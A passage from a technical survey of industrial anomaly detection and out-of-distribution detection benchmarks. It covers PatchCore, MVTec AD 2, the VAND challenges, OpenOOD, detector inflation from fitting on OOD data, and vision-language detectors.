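PatchCore also produces a map with an anomaly score for each pixel, which shows where the defect is. The usual measure of such a map is AU-PRO, the area under the per-region overlap curve. At a threshold t, let F be the set of flagged pixels, and let C₁, …, C_N be the separate defect regions in the test images. The overlap is the average share of each region that the detector flags:

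$$\text{PRO}(t)=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{|F\cap C_k|}{|C_k|}.$$

The overlap score weights each defective region equally, whatever its size. Suppose one defect covers 1,000 pixels and another covers 10, and the detector flags 900 pixels of the first and none of the second. It has found 89% of all defective pixels, but its overlap score is 45%, the average of 90% and 0%.

Lowering the threshold raises the overlap but also flags more normal pixels. AU-PRO is the area under the overlap curve up to a chosen false-positive rate L, divided by L so that a perfect map scores 100%. The usual limit is 0.30, at which a random map scores 15%. Some researchers use 0.05 because a detector that flags 30% of normal pixels would be unusable in a factory. At 0.05, a random map scores 2.5%, and real detectors also score much lower than at 0.30. AU-PRO values are therefore comparable only if they use the same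 limit.

On MVTec-AD, PatchCore scores between 93.1% and 93.5% on this measure, depending on how much of its bank it keeps.

### Aero-engine blades

In MVTec-AD, the objects appear at a consistent size and in roughly the same position. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Industrial Anomaly Detection with Domain Shift*, photographed aero-engine blades under less regular conditions. Their dataset AeBAD-S has 521 normal training images with blades at different scales and positions. One part of the test set keeps the training conditions, and the other three change the background, the lighting or the viewpoint. The table gives image AUROC in per cent:

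| Method | Same conditions | New background | New lighting | New viewpoint | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 75.2 | 74.1 | 74.6 | 60.1 | 71.0 |
| Reverse Distillation | 82.4 | 84.3 | 85.5 | 71.9 | 81.0 |
| MMR | 85.6 | 84.4 | 88.8 | 79.9 | 84.7 |
| RIAD | 38.6 | 41.6 | 46.8 | 33.0 | 40.0 |

PatchCore's average is 28 points lower on the blade images than on MVTec-AD. It is already 24 points lower when the conditions stay the same, so changed conditions are not the main reason for the gap. The blades are harder because their positions vary and some defects along the edge are tiny. A new background or new lighting lowers PatchCore's score by about one point, while a new viewpoint lowers it by 15. These differences are approximate because the four parts of the dataset contain different numbers of images and may differ in difficulty.

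PatchCore locates defects much better than you would expect from its AUROC. Its region-overlap score is 89.5% under the same conditions and 84.0% from new viewpoints. The two measures differ because AUROC is based on image scores, and an image's score depends on its single most unusual patch. A false alarm in one patch covers only 1/784 of the picture (0.13%), so it hardly affects the overlap score, but it can give a normal blade a higher score than a damaged one. Zhang and colleagues' heat maps show this happening when the viewpoint changes.

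Zhang and colleagues' method, MMR, hides 40% of the patches in each training image and learns to predict their features from the rest. A patch gets a high anomaly score when its features differ from the prediction. MMR leads on AeBAD-S but is slightly behind the best methods on MVTec-AD. RIAD, which reconstructs pixels instead of features, scores below chance in all four parts of AeBAD-S. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to RIAD making larger reconstruction errors on complex details, since undamaged blades also have such details.

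### MVTec AD 2

By 2025, leading methods on MVTec-AD often differed by less than one percentage point, too little for a meaningful comparison. Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025), in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset*, therefore introduced a harder collection of more than 8,000 images. Its eight categories are cans, fabric, fruit jelly, rice, sheet metal, vials, wall plugs and walnuts. They include transparent and overlapping objects, and normal examples can differ greatly from one another. Some defects are extremely small, such as a piece of plastic in the rice images that may cover less than 0.1% of the picture.

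All the methods that Heckler-Kram and colleagues tested had an average AU-PRO below 60%. *SuperAD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports 53.8% for PatchCore, about 40 points below its result on MVTec-AD. The paper gives the AU-PRO limit as 0.05, but it was more likely 0.30. *Reproducing INP-Former* (Liang and Osorio Rivera, 2026) quotes results for the 0.05 limit from a later version of the dataset paper, where PatchCore scores only 28.8% or 41.9%, depending on the image size.

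Liang and Osorio Rivera retrained a more recent detector, INP-Former, on both datasets. INP-Former summarises the normal content of each test image in a few vectors, called prototypes, and then tries to rebuild the image's features from them. Defects should be harder to rebuild because the prototypes do not represent them. INP-Former's image AUROC was 99.7% on MVTec-AD and 63.4% on MVTec AD 2. On wall plugs it was 46.1%, worse than chance.

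These results come from a small public test set with 4 to 12 normal images per category and lighting condition, so the figures for single categories are uncertain. The overall drop is too large to be explained by the size of the test set.

INP-Former can miss many small defects despite its 99.7% AUROC on MVTec-AD. Liang and Osorio Rivera set one threshold for all categories, two standard deviations above the mean score of the normal images. Only 64% of the 250 images with the smallest defects scored above it. The AUROC is calculated separately for each category and then averaged, so it can be high even if no single threshold works for all of them.

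MVTec AD 2 also includes changes in lighting. The labels of its main test images are not public, and researchers submit their predictions to a server for scoring. One hidden test set has the same lighting as the training data. The other shows the same scenes with lighting drawn at random from between four and six conditions. The table gives AU-PRO in per cent with the 0.05 limit:

| Method | Image size in pixels | Training lighting | Mixed lighting |
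|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 256 × 256 | 28.8 | 26.0 |
| PatchCore | 512 × 512 | 41.9 | 35.8 |
| EfficientAD | 256 × 256 | 30.8 | 19.2 |
| EfficientAD | 512 × 512 | 40.0 | 25.3 |
| INP-Former, six prototypes | 392 × 392 | 34.5 | 28.5 |
| INP-Former, one prototype | 392 × 392 | 37.1 | 34.0 |
| SuperAD | Shorter side 448 or 672 | 60.5 | 58.4 |

EfficientAD, a detector built for speed, loses up to 15 points when the lighting changes. Lighting affects PatchCore less than image size does. PatchCore loses at most 6 points under mixed lighting, but gains 10 to 13 when image size increases from 256 to 512 pixels. In a small image, a tiny defect may cover less than a pixel.

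All the detectors except SuperAD score below 42% even with the training lighting. Changed lighting therefore explains only part of the drop from MVTec-AD to MVTec AD 2, and harder products and smaller defects also contribute. INP-Former's results on the public test set support this, since its AUROC is only 68.2% with regular lighting alone.

INP-Former's default of six prototypes works well on MVTec-AD, where using a single prototype lowers the AUROC from 99.7% to 98.4%. On the harder MVTec AD 2, one prototype does better than six, so settings that work well on MVTec-AD may not suit harder benchmarks.

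### The VAND challenges

The Visual Anomaly and Novelty Detection (VAND) workshop used MVTec AD 2 for a competition in 2025. Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Reality*, report the final results. The organisers ranked entries by F1 over pixels, which is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, or 2PR/(P + R). Recall is the share of defective pixels that the detector flags. Unlike AUROC and AU-PRO, F1 requires each team to choose a threshold. The table gives F1 in per cent for the five valid entries and three older methods:

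| Method | Training lighting | Mixed lighting |
|---|---|---|
| ISVL | 53.8 | 51.4 |
| RoBiS | 51.0 | 46.5 |
| ASEG | 50.4 | 44.5 |
| SuperAD | 47.8 | 43.2 |
| Filter-Former | 44.4 | 39.7 |
| MSFlow | 21.8 | 9.0 |
| Reverse Distillation | 18.1 | 16.7 |
| PatchCore | 3.7 | 3.4 |

A high F1 is hard to reach when defects are small. If defects cover 0.1% of all pixels, a detector that flags every defective pixel but also 0.5% of the normal ones has an F1 of only 29%, because about five in six flagged pixels are false alarms.

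PatchCore's F1 of 3.7% probably understates how well it works. SuperAD works in much the same way, with a memory bank built from 16 normal images per category, but it uses larger images and a newer pretrained network, DINOv2. SuperAD's F1 is about 13 times PatchCore's, while its AU-PRO is only about 1.4 times PatchCore's at 512 pixels. The choice of threshold could explain much of this difference, because F1 depends on a single threshold and AU-PRO does not. Zhang and colleagues tuned SuperAD's threshold on the labelled defects in the public test set, which a factory with only normal images could not do.

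SuperAD's F1 also varies widely between products. Under the training lighting, it is 77.4% on fabric and 13.7% on wall plugs. On cans, it falls from 17.3% to 1.9% when the lighting varies. SuperAD also misses some defects where a part is missing, perhaps because what remains visible looks like something already in the bank.

The other four entries build on INP-Former. Several teams trained their models with artificially altered images to prepare them for new lighting, and ISVL cut large images into tiles to preserve small details. No team reported how much time or memory its method needed, so these results do not show whether the winning methods are fast enough for a production line.

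A second track tested logical anomalies, such as a bottle of orange juice with a cherry label. Every patch of such a bottle can look normal, so the detector has to take into account how the parts fit together. Teams could use at most eight normal images per category. The winner, FastLogSAD, had an F1 of 93.6% for classifying whole images, compared with 78.0% for WinCLIP, an earlier method based on a vision-language model. WinCLIP barely beat a random detector, which scores 77.3% because most test images are anomalous and flagging all of them gives a high F1. The organisers warn that the test images may have been in the training data of the large pretrained models behind the winning entries.

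The 2026 competition ran from 1 April to 14 May. It used MVTec AD 2 again and added Kaputt 2, a dataset of damaged retail goods. VAND's *Visual Anomaly and Novelty Detection 2026 Challenge* page lists a prize for efficiency, which addresses one weakness of the previous year's competition, but it does not list any results.

On the first version of Kaputt, no anomaly detector tested exceeded an AUROC of 56.96% (Höfer and Henning, 2025). Such goods are difficult because they appear in many poses, and a crease or a printed hole may be part of an undamaged product. Supervised classifiers trained on many labelled defects reached 94.27%, according to *Kaputt* (2025). The images therefore contain enough information to identify most damage, but these anomaly detectors could not learn what to look for from normal examples.

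### Real-IAD

*Real-IAD* (2024) introduced a much larger collection of industrial images. It photographs each component from five angles.

| Dataset | Categories | Normal images | Anomalous images | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD | 15 | 4,096 | 1,258 | Little besides the defects |
| AeBAD-S | 1 | 1,011 | 1,149 | Viewpoint, lighting, background |
| MVTec AD 2 | 8 | 4,705 | 3,299 | Lighting |
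| Real-IAD | 30 | 99,721 | 51,329 | Camera angle |

Defects in Real-IAD cover between 0.01% and 6.75% of the image. In a 224 × 224 pixel image, the smallest would cover about five pixels, much less than one of PatchCore's patches. The five angles also complicate labelling, because a scratch on the back of a part may be invisible from the front. Researchers can score each photograph separately or combine all five into one decision about the part.

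*One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (2025) reports that a single method can beat earlier ones on both MVTec-AD and Real-IAD, but a detector trained on one dataset may still do poorly on the other. Liang and Osorio Rivera took a version of INP-Former trained on Real-IAD and tested it on two other datasets without further training. Its image AUROC was 69.2% on MVTec-AD and 51.5%, close to chance, on VisA, a set of industrial images with 12 categories. After they adapted about 5% of the model's parameters using normal images from each new dataset, the scores rose to 98.2% and 94.4%. The model had not learned to recognise damage in general from Real-IAD's 30 kinds of component, and still needed to learn what each new product normally looks like.

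## Results for image classifiers that meet unknown classes

A classifier trained on 1,000 kinds of object gives one of those 1,000 names to every photograph, even a photograph of something else. Post-hoc detectors use the numbers that the classifier has already computed to identify images that may belong to an unknown class. They can miss an unknown class because the classifier has learnt only what it needs to tell its own classes apart, and the unknown class may differ from them in other ways.

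### Four scores from a trained classifier

A classifier first turns an image x into a vector of features, h(x), and then turns the features into one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits L₁, …, L_C into probabilities. The oldest post-hoc score, based on the maximum softmax probability, is low when one class gets nearly all of the probability:

$$p_c(x)=\frac{e^{L_c(x)}}{\sum_{j}e^{L_j(x)}},\qquad s_{\text{softmax}}(x)=1-\max_c p_c(x).$$

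The energy score uses the same logits without converting them into probabilities:

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x)=-\log\sum_{c}e^{L_c(x)} .$$

It is high when every logit is low, which means that the network has found little evidence for any class.

The two scores can disagree. Suppose a classifier knows cats, dogs and trucks, and receives a photograph of a dog that looks a little like a cat and another of a flower:

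| Image | Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Largest probability | Softmax score | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 8, 9, 1 | 73% | 0.27 | −9.3 |
| Flower | 4, 0, 0 | 96% | 0.04 | −4.0 |

The softmax score ranks the dog as less familiar than the flower, and the energy score correctly ranks them the other way round. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to each of the flower's logits would leave its probabilities unchanged, but it would lower the energy score from −4.0 to −9.0. The softmax score would do better on a fox with logits of 9, 9 and 0, which would have the highest softmax score of the three (0.50) but the lowest energy score (−9.7).

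Two other common scores use the features instead of the logits. The Mahalanobis score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean, μ_c, adjusted for how the features vary within classes:

$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x)=\min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_c).$$

The matrix Σ records this variation. A deviation of 2 units adds only 1 to the score in a direction where the standard deviation is 2, but it adds 16 where the standard deviation is 0.5. The nearest-neighbour score is the kNN distance applied to the classifier's features, usually after scaling each vector to length 1:

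$$s_{\text{kNN}}(x)=\lVert z(x)-z^{(k)}\rVert,\qquad z(x)=\frac{h(x)}{\lVert h(x)\rVert},$$

where z⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th closest training vector. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, describe the trade-off between the two. The Mahalanobis score is compact but assumes that every class forms a cloud of the same shape, which may be false in a deep network. kNN makes no such assumption, but it has to store and search the training vectors.

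### How OpenOOD separates near from far

Researchers used to choose their own OOD datasets and often tuned their detectors on the test images. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, set up a common test with four collections of normal data:

| Normal data | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
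| ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

CIFAR-100 has the same kind of small photographs as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. SVHN shows house numbers, and Places365 shows scenes. ImageNet-1K is the usual 1,000-class ImageNet, and ImageNet-200 is a smaller version for researchers with less computing power. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because their content overlapped with the CIFAR classes.

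This benchmark defines "near" and "far" differently for CIFAR and ImageNet. For CIFAR, near-OOD images show objects, as the normal images do, while far-OOD images show digits, patterns or scenes. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied for such a rule, so Zhang and colleagues called a dataset near if existing detectors did badly on it, which makes ImageNet's near-OOD images harder by definition.

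OpenOOD also provides separate OOD images for tuning, with classes that do not occur among the OOD test images. For ImageNet, these are 1,763 images from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the test datasets. A further version of the test counts blurred, stylised and newly collected images of the known classes as normal, so a detector that reacts to any unusual appearance will wrongly flag some of them. Zhang and colleagues found this version difficult for all current methods.

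The most recent broad comparison is by Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*. They ran 11 detectors on 11 public ImageNet classifiers and on six network designs that they trained on CIFAR-100. The table gives average AUROC in per cent for five of the detectors:

| Detector | ImageNet near | ImageNet far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 77.2 | 85.2 | 78.1 | 75.0 |
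| Energy | 71.8 | 78.5 | 78.5 | 77.0 |
| kNN | 76.1 | 89.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 79.9 | 92.3 | 75.4 | 81.2 |
| VarRatio | 82.0 | 93.8 | 76.5 | 82.8 |

Mahalanobis++ scales the features to length 1 before measuring distances, and VarRatio is Lee and Kang's modification of it. The kNN results look slightly better than they should because Lee and Kang chose k using the test data.

On CIFAR-100, the softmax and energy scores do worse on the far datasets than on the near ones. The network can assign a photograph of a digit to a class with high confidence, even though the photograph looks nothing like the training data.

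With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, VarRatio, the best of the 11 detectors on ImageNet, accepts 29% of far-OOD images and 60% of near-OOD ones.

### No detector leads on every pair of datasets

Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, tested the main detectors of the time on 16 pairs of a normal and an OOD dataset. Mahalanobis beat softmax on 14 pairs and ODIN, a variant of softmax that rescales the logits and slightly alters the image, on 12. When the classifiers had only a tenth of the training data, Mahalanobis beat ODIN on three pairs. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this drop to the amount of data needed to estimate Σ.

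They also built two artificial datasets, each with two classes of points in a plane, to show how such reversals arise. In one, the OOD points lie far from both the data and the boundary between the classes. A linear classifier becomes more confident with distance from the boundary, so softmax has an AUROC of 0%, while the distance to the nearest training point gives 100%. In the other, the OOD points lie close to the boundary and to a few stray normal points. Softmax reaches 100% there, and the distance to the nearest training point only 32.5%.

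Newer detectors still do well on some datasets and poorly on others. In *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) compared 12 of them on the OpenOOD datasets. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, a kernel version of PCA came first on MNIST, SVHN and Textures and last on CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and Places365. With ImageNet as the normal data, kNN was the best of the 12 on Textures, at 93.7%, but reached only 57.5% on SSB-hard. Pasarkar and Dieng's own method had the highest average on all three benchmarks but did not come first on every dataset.

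The type of network can matter more than the dataset. ASH prunes and rescales a network's features before computing an energy score. Its far-OOD AUROC on ImageNet is 95.7% with ResNet-50, a convolutional network, but Yahiaoui and colleagues report 51.6% and 44.6% with two transformers. With the energy score alone, AUROC ranges from 52.5% to 90.4% across Lee and Kang's ImageNet classifiers.

Yahiaoui and colleagues also found one reason far and near results can move in opposite directions. Their detector records the range of each feature in the training data and counts how many of a new image's features fall outside it. On CIFAR-100, adding features from earlier layers raised the far-OOD AUROC from 83.5% to 90.0% but lowered the near-OOD AUROC from 79.6% to 77.1%. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges and textures, which differ greatly between photographs and digits but hardly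 at all between CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, which come from the same source.

### Learning the dataset instead of novelty

Some researchers fit part of the detector on OOD images, rather than only tuning it on them, and then test it on other images from the same OOD dataset. The detector can't pass this test by memorising particular images, but it can pass by learning what that dataset looks like. A detector fitted on Textures could learn to recognise patterned surfaces and still fail to detect unknown animals.

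Lee and Kang measured how much this matters. They split the normal test images and each OOD dataset t into halves. In the usual procedure, they fitted the detector on one half of the normal images and one half of t, and tested it on the other halves, which gives an AUROC of w(t). In the stricter procedure, they fitted it on halves of all the *other* OOD datasets and tested it on exactly the same images as before, which gives h(t). They call the average difference the inflation:

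$$I=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\big(w(t)-h(t)\big),$$

where T is the set of OOD datasets, five for ImageNet and six for CIFAR-100.

They also needed a reference score that nobody had fitted or tuned, and designed VarRatio for this purpose. If d_c is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class c, the score is

$$s(x)=\log\frac{\min_c d_c(x)}{\operatorname{Var}_c d_c(x)}.$$

The score is high when an image is far from every class and about equally far from each. The next table compares it with detectors fitted on OOD data. "Reported" is the AUROC under the usual procedure, and "kept" is the AUROC on an unseen OOD dataset, both in per cent.

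| What Lee and Kang fitted | ImageNet reported | ImageNet kept | CIFAR-100 reported | CIFAR-100 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 89.1 | 89.1 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| One constant, chosen on a validation dataset | 89.4 | 89.4 | 80.7 | 80.7 |
| One constant, chosen on the target dataset | 89.9 | 89.4 | 82.3 | 80.8 |
| Linear formula on 13 summary scores | 92.1 | 90.2 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| Neural network on 13 summary scores | 93.4 | 89.8 | 87.6 | 79.8 |
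| Linear formula on all features | 98.9 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 74.7 |
| Neural network on all features | 99.1 | 91.4 | 94.2 | 74.5 |

On ImageNet, a detector that uses a linear formula on all the features scores 98.9%, but its score falls to 91.7% on a dataset it has not seen. The change is larger at a fixed threshold, where the share of OOD images it accepts rises from 5% to 35% on ImageNet and from 26% to 80% on CIFAR-100.

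Fitting sometimes helps, however. On ImageNet, the linear formula still beats VarRatio by 2.5 points on unseen datasets, about a quarter of its reported advantage. On CIFAR-100, it falls 6 points below VarRatio, so someone who chose it because of its 94.5% would have done better with VarRatio, which needs no fitting.

Ordinary overfitting, in which a large model memorises its training examples, does not explain the loss. Lee and Kang kept the 13 summary scores but increased the fitted parameters from 13 to about 540,000. The reported AUROC rose from 92.1% to 93.4% on ImageNet and fell only slightly, from 90.2% to 89.8%, on unseen datasets.

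The exception is a single constant, the weight α in the score min_c d_c − α Var_c d_c. OpenOOD's users usually choose such settings on the validation dataset. Lee and Kang found no inflation from this practice, so it seems safe. Their evidence is somewhat limited, because for four of the five ImageNet datasets both procedures choose the constant on data from elsewhere, which leaves little room for a difference. The score with the constant also performs almost no better than VarRatio, which has no such constant.

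The OpenOOD results for outlier exposure suggest a similar pattern. This method trains the classifier to be unsure about an extra set of images. For CIFAR-100, these images come from ImageNet classes outside Tiny ImageNet, and they resemble the near-OOD datasets more than the far ones. Zhang and colleagues found that outlier exposure on CIFAR-100 beat ordinary softmax by 8 points on near OOD and by less than 4 on far OOD. On ImageNet-200, it gained 1.5 points on near OOD and lost about 1 on far OOD.

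### The control that hides class identity

Lee and Kang suspected that fitted detectors recognise an OOD dataset by the known classes it resembles. Images from Textures might often lie close to the class "honeycomb", for example, and a detector could learn to flag anything near that class. To test this, they gave the detector a list of an image's distances to every class, either in the original order or sorted by size. Sorting keeps the same numbers but hides which class each distance belongs to. With the classes cat, dog and truck, the lists (2, 9, 7) and (9, 2, 7) both become (2, 7, 9).

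| Input | Inflation on ImageNet | Inflation on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Distances in class order | 8.3 points | 16.8 points |
| Sorted distances | 3.1 points | 6.8 points |

The unsorted list caused more inflation than the sorted list on all 17 networks. Class identity therefore accounts for much of the inflation, but the sorted list also inflates the result. Hiding class identity by sorting the list does not always produce a better detector. On unseen ImageNet datasets, the unsorted list had the higher average AUROC (90.1% against 88.9%), while on CIFAR-100 the sorted list led by about 4 points.

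For linear detectors the effect has a simple geometry. Let Δ_t be the displacement from the mean of the normal images to the mean of OOD dataset t, measured relative to the spread of the data. Let θ_t be the angle between Δ_t and the average displacement of the other OOD datasets. Lee and Kang show that the loss of separation is

$$d'_{\text{reported}}-d'_{\text{kept}}=\lVert\Delta_t\rVert\,(1-\cos\theta_t),$$

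where d′ converts into AUROC as Φ(d′/√2), with Φ the cumulative Gaussian distribution. If the displacement has length 3, a detector fitted on the target dataset reaches about 98%. Inputs that hide class identity have an average cosine of 0.91, which would leave about 97% on an unseen dataset. Inputs that reveal it have an average cosine of 0.42, which would leave about 81%. The formula assumes that normal and OOD data have the same spread, yet its predictions rank the measured inflation almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97 over 274 combinations of input and ImageNet classifier.

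With class identity visible, fitting the detector on four other OOD datasets instead of one reduced the inflation on ImageNet from 13.7 points to 8.3. The inflation was still falling at four datasets, so a much more varied collection might reduce it further.

### Test sets with images in the wrong group

All of these scores are accurate only if the images labelled as OOD show unknown classes. If 10% of them show a known class, even a perfect detector will score those images like normal ones. Its AUROC is then 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%. At the usual threshold it accepts 9.5% of the supposed OOD images, and these correct decisions count as errors.

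NINCO is a response to this problem. Its creators checked samples from 11 popular OOD datasets by hand and found images of ImageNet classes among them. They then collected 5,879 new images and inspected each one to make sure it showed no known class. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a strong ImageNet classifier. Across the 11 original datasets, the best detector for each dataset accepted an average of 22.6% of OOD images. On the combined samples that remained after cleaning, the best detector accepted 12.2%. The two collections mix the datasets in different proportions, so contamination may explain only part of the difference.

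The normal images also contain mistakes. Rozumnyi and colleagues started from 2,597 ImageNet validation images that an earlier relabelling project could not assign to any of the 1,000 classes. Two annotators judged each image using a description from GPT-5.4, a reverse image search and the most similar ImageNet classes, and a third joined them to settle disagreements. The annotators found a known class in 962 of the images and could not decide on 980. The remaining 655 showed something outside ImageNet's classes, such as a Denison barb, a freshwater fish that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray.

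These 655 images make up Fi-ImageNet-1k. They were only 1.3% of the validation set, so they can hardly have distorted earlier scores, but they are a very hard test of their own:

| OOD dataset | Best AUROC with EVA02-L | Share of OOD images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenImage-O | 98.8% | 5.8% |
| NINCO | 96.7% | 16.9% |
| SSB-hard | 92.7% | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 84.2% | 65.0% |

The images come from the same collection as the normal data, which makes the test fairer because a detector cannot rely on differences in how people gathered them. But human checkers once accepted every image as a member of a known class, and more than half show a close relative of that class, such as another breed or species. A classifier in use will meet many unknown objects that are easier to detect than these.

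### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scores and cleaner test sets will not solve the underlying problem. Logit-based detectors measure whether the classifier is unsure which known label to give, and feature-based detectors measure whether the image's features are far from those seen in training. The paper shows that both can differ from what a user wants to know, which is whether the image comes from a different distribution.

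Uncertainty is an unreliable sign of an unknown class for two reasons. First, some normal images are ambiguous because they contain objects from several ImageNet classes. When Li and colleagues tested how well logit-based detectors separated only these images from ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from unknown classes, the AUROC was only about 60%. Second, classifiers label some unknown images confidently. On the striped patterns in Textures, all the logit-based methods performed about as well as chance.

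Detection based on a classifier's features fails when training didn't require the classifier to learn what distinguishes the unknown class from the known ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network hadn't been trained to separate cats from dogs, so their features overlapped almost completely, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%.

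To estimate how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled examples of both normal and OOD features. Even with these labels, which no real detector has, this "oracle" could not fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD. With the largest network they tested, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was still more than 5 points short of perfect. A non-linear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses, so Li and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they call this error irreducible.

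The features also contain a lot of information that is irrelevant to detecting any given OOD dataset. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but directions chosen for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others. Lee and Kang's results are consistent with this, and they note that there is no general theoretical guarantee that a rule fitted to one OOD distribution will work on another.

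An extra class for "anything else" has the same limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

A detector can be useful without estimating the probability that an image is OOD, as long as its scores usually agree with that probability. VarRatio uses no OOD data, so nobody can have fitted it to the test datasets, and it reaches 93.8% on far-OOD ImageNet images. Li and colleagues prefer estimating the probability itself, but that is difficult too. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is OOD depends on the ratio p(x | OOD)/p(x), and normal data contain no information about the numerator. Any detector, including one that estimates this probability directly, therefore has to assume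 something about what the unknown images look like.

This reply works well for images that clearly differ from the training data. It is much weaker for neighbouring classes, where VarRatio accepts 60% of the ImageNet test images. Li and colleagues are right that a classifier's features can lack the information needed for detection, but their evidence does not show that post-hoc detection is pointless in general.

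### Models that have already seen the unknown classes

Vision-language models such as CLIP are trained on images paired with text, and they give an image and a matching description similar representations. They classify a photograph by comparing it with class names that the user supplies. The training data may cover thousands of things that are not on the user's list, so an "unknown" class is one missing from the list, even if the model was trained on examples of it.

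Some detectors make use of this by adding names from outside the list. If t_c are the embeddings of the known names and t̂_m those of the added ones, the anomaly score is the share of the similarity that falls on the added names:

$$s(x)=\frac{\sum_m a(x,\hat t_m)}{\sum_c a(x,t_c)+\sum_m a(x,\hat t_m)},\qquad a(x,t)=e^{\cos(x,t)/0.01}.$$

Suppose a photograph of a Denison barb has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with "electric ray" and 0.32 with "Denison barb", and much less with every other name. The term for "Denison barb" is then e² ≈ 7.4 times the term for "electric ray", and the anomaly score is 0.88. If "Denison barb" is not on the list, the score is close to 0 and the detector accepts the fish as an electric ray.

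Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight vision-language models on Fi-ImageNet-1k with different sets of added names:

| Names added to the 1,000 known classes | Average share of OOD images accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 77.8% |
| 5,000 dictionary words unlike the known classes | 74.6% |
| About 19,600 close relatives of the known classes, proposed by a GPT model | 58.6% |
| The true names of the 522 unknown classes | 13.8% |

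The method in the last row is not usable as a detector because it requires knowing the unknown classes in advance. Its result shows that the models can already distinguish most of these images from the known classes and mainly lack the right names to compare them with. Naming the anomaly category likewise helped GPT-4o on four of the five text datasets. Names of close relatives help far more than dictionary words because most of the difficult images show close relatives. Rozumnyi and colleagues did not check which classes or images were in the models' training data, so their experiment does not directly measure the effect of pretraining.

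Ordinary classifiers can have the same advantage. Several widely used ones, including ConvNeXt-B, train on the labels of ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet, before developers adapt them to the usual 1,000 classes. The 980 classes of SSB-hard also come from ImageNet-21K, so these classifiers have probably trained on labelled examples of the classes that the benchmark counts as unknown. Their scores on SSB-hard are therefore weak evidence of how they would respond to an object that was absent from all of their training data.

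## Controlled experiments on why results vary

Two benchmark datasets usually differ in several ways, such as the kind of anomaly, the embedding and the training data. If a detector does better on one, any of these differences could be the cause. Several groups have therefore changed one thing at a time and kept the rest as constant as they could.

### Four kinds of artificial anomaly

Real tables often contain a mixture of anomalies of unknown types. Han and colleagues replaced them with artificial ones. For each of ADBench's 47 tables, they discarded the original anomalies, fitted a statistical model to the normal rows and drew new normal rows from it. They then altered the model to produce one kind of anomaly at a time:

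| Kind | Change to the model | Resulting anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Multiply the covariance by 5 | Points around the same centres, spread about 2.2 times as widely |
| Global | Draw each feature uniformly between 1.1 times its minimum and 1.1 times its maximum | Points scattered across the whole range |
| Dependency | Draw the features independently of one another | Ordinary values in unusual combinations |
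| Clustered | Multiply the mean of each feature by 5 | Groups of similar points away from the normal data |

The model is a mixture of Gaussian clusters, except for dependency anomalies. There, a vine copula describes how the features of normal rows vary together. The next table gives average AUROC in per cent for seven of the 14 unsupervised detectors:

| Detector | Local | Global | Dependency | Clustered |
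|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOF | 93.7 | 92.3 | 88.0 | 47.2 |
| kNN | 91.1 | 99.9 | 89.9 | 83.6 |
| Isolation forest | 88.7 | 99.7 | 78.7 | 96.9 |
| PCA | 87.0 | 99.3 | 64.7 | 97.8 |
| One-class SVM | 86.8 | 98.7 | 64.1 | 95.5 |
| ECOD | 85.5 | 98.2 | 62.2 | 91.3 |
| HBOS | 85.4 | 99.3 | 62.1 | 96.6 |

LOF is significantly better than the other detectors on local anomalies, and kNN is significantly better on global ones. On clustered anomalies, LOF falls slightly below chance because the area around each anomaly is as dense as the areas around its neighbours. One-class SVM has the best average rank on clustered anomalies, although PCA has a higher average AUROC. *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection* (2019) also describes LOF's tendency to mistake some members of a distant cluster of anomalies for normal points.

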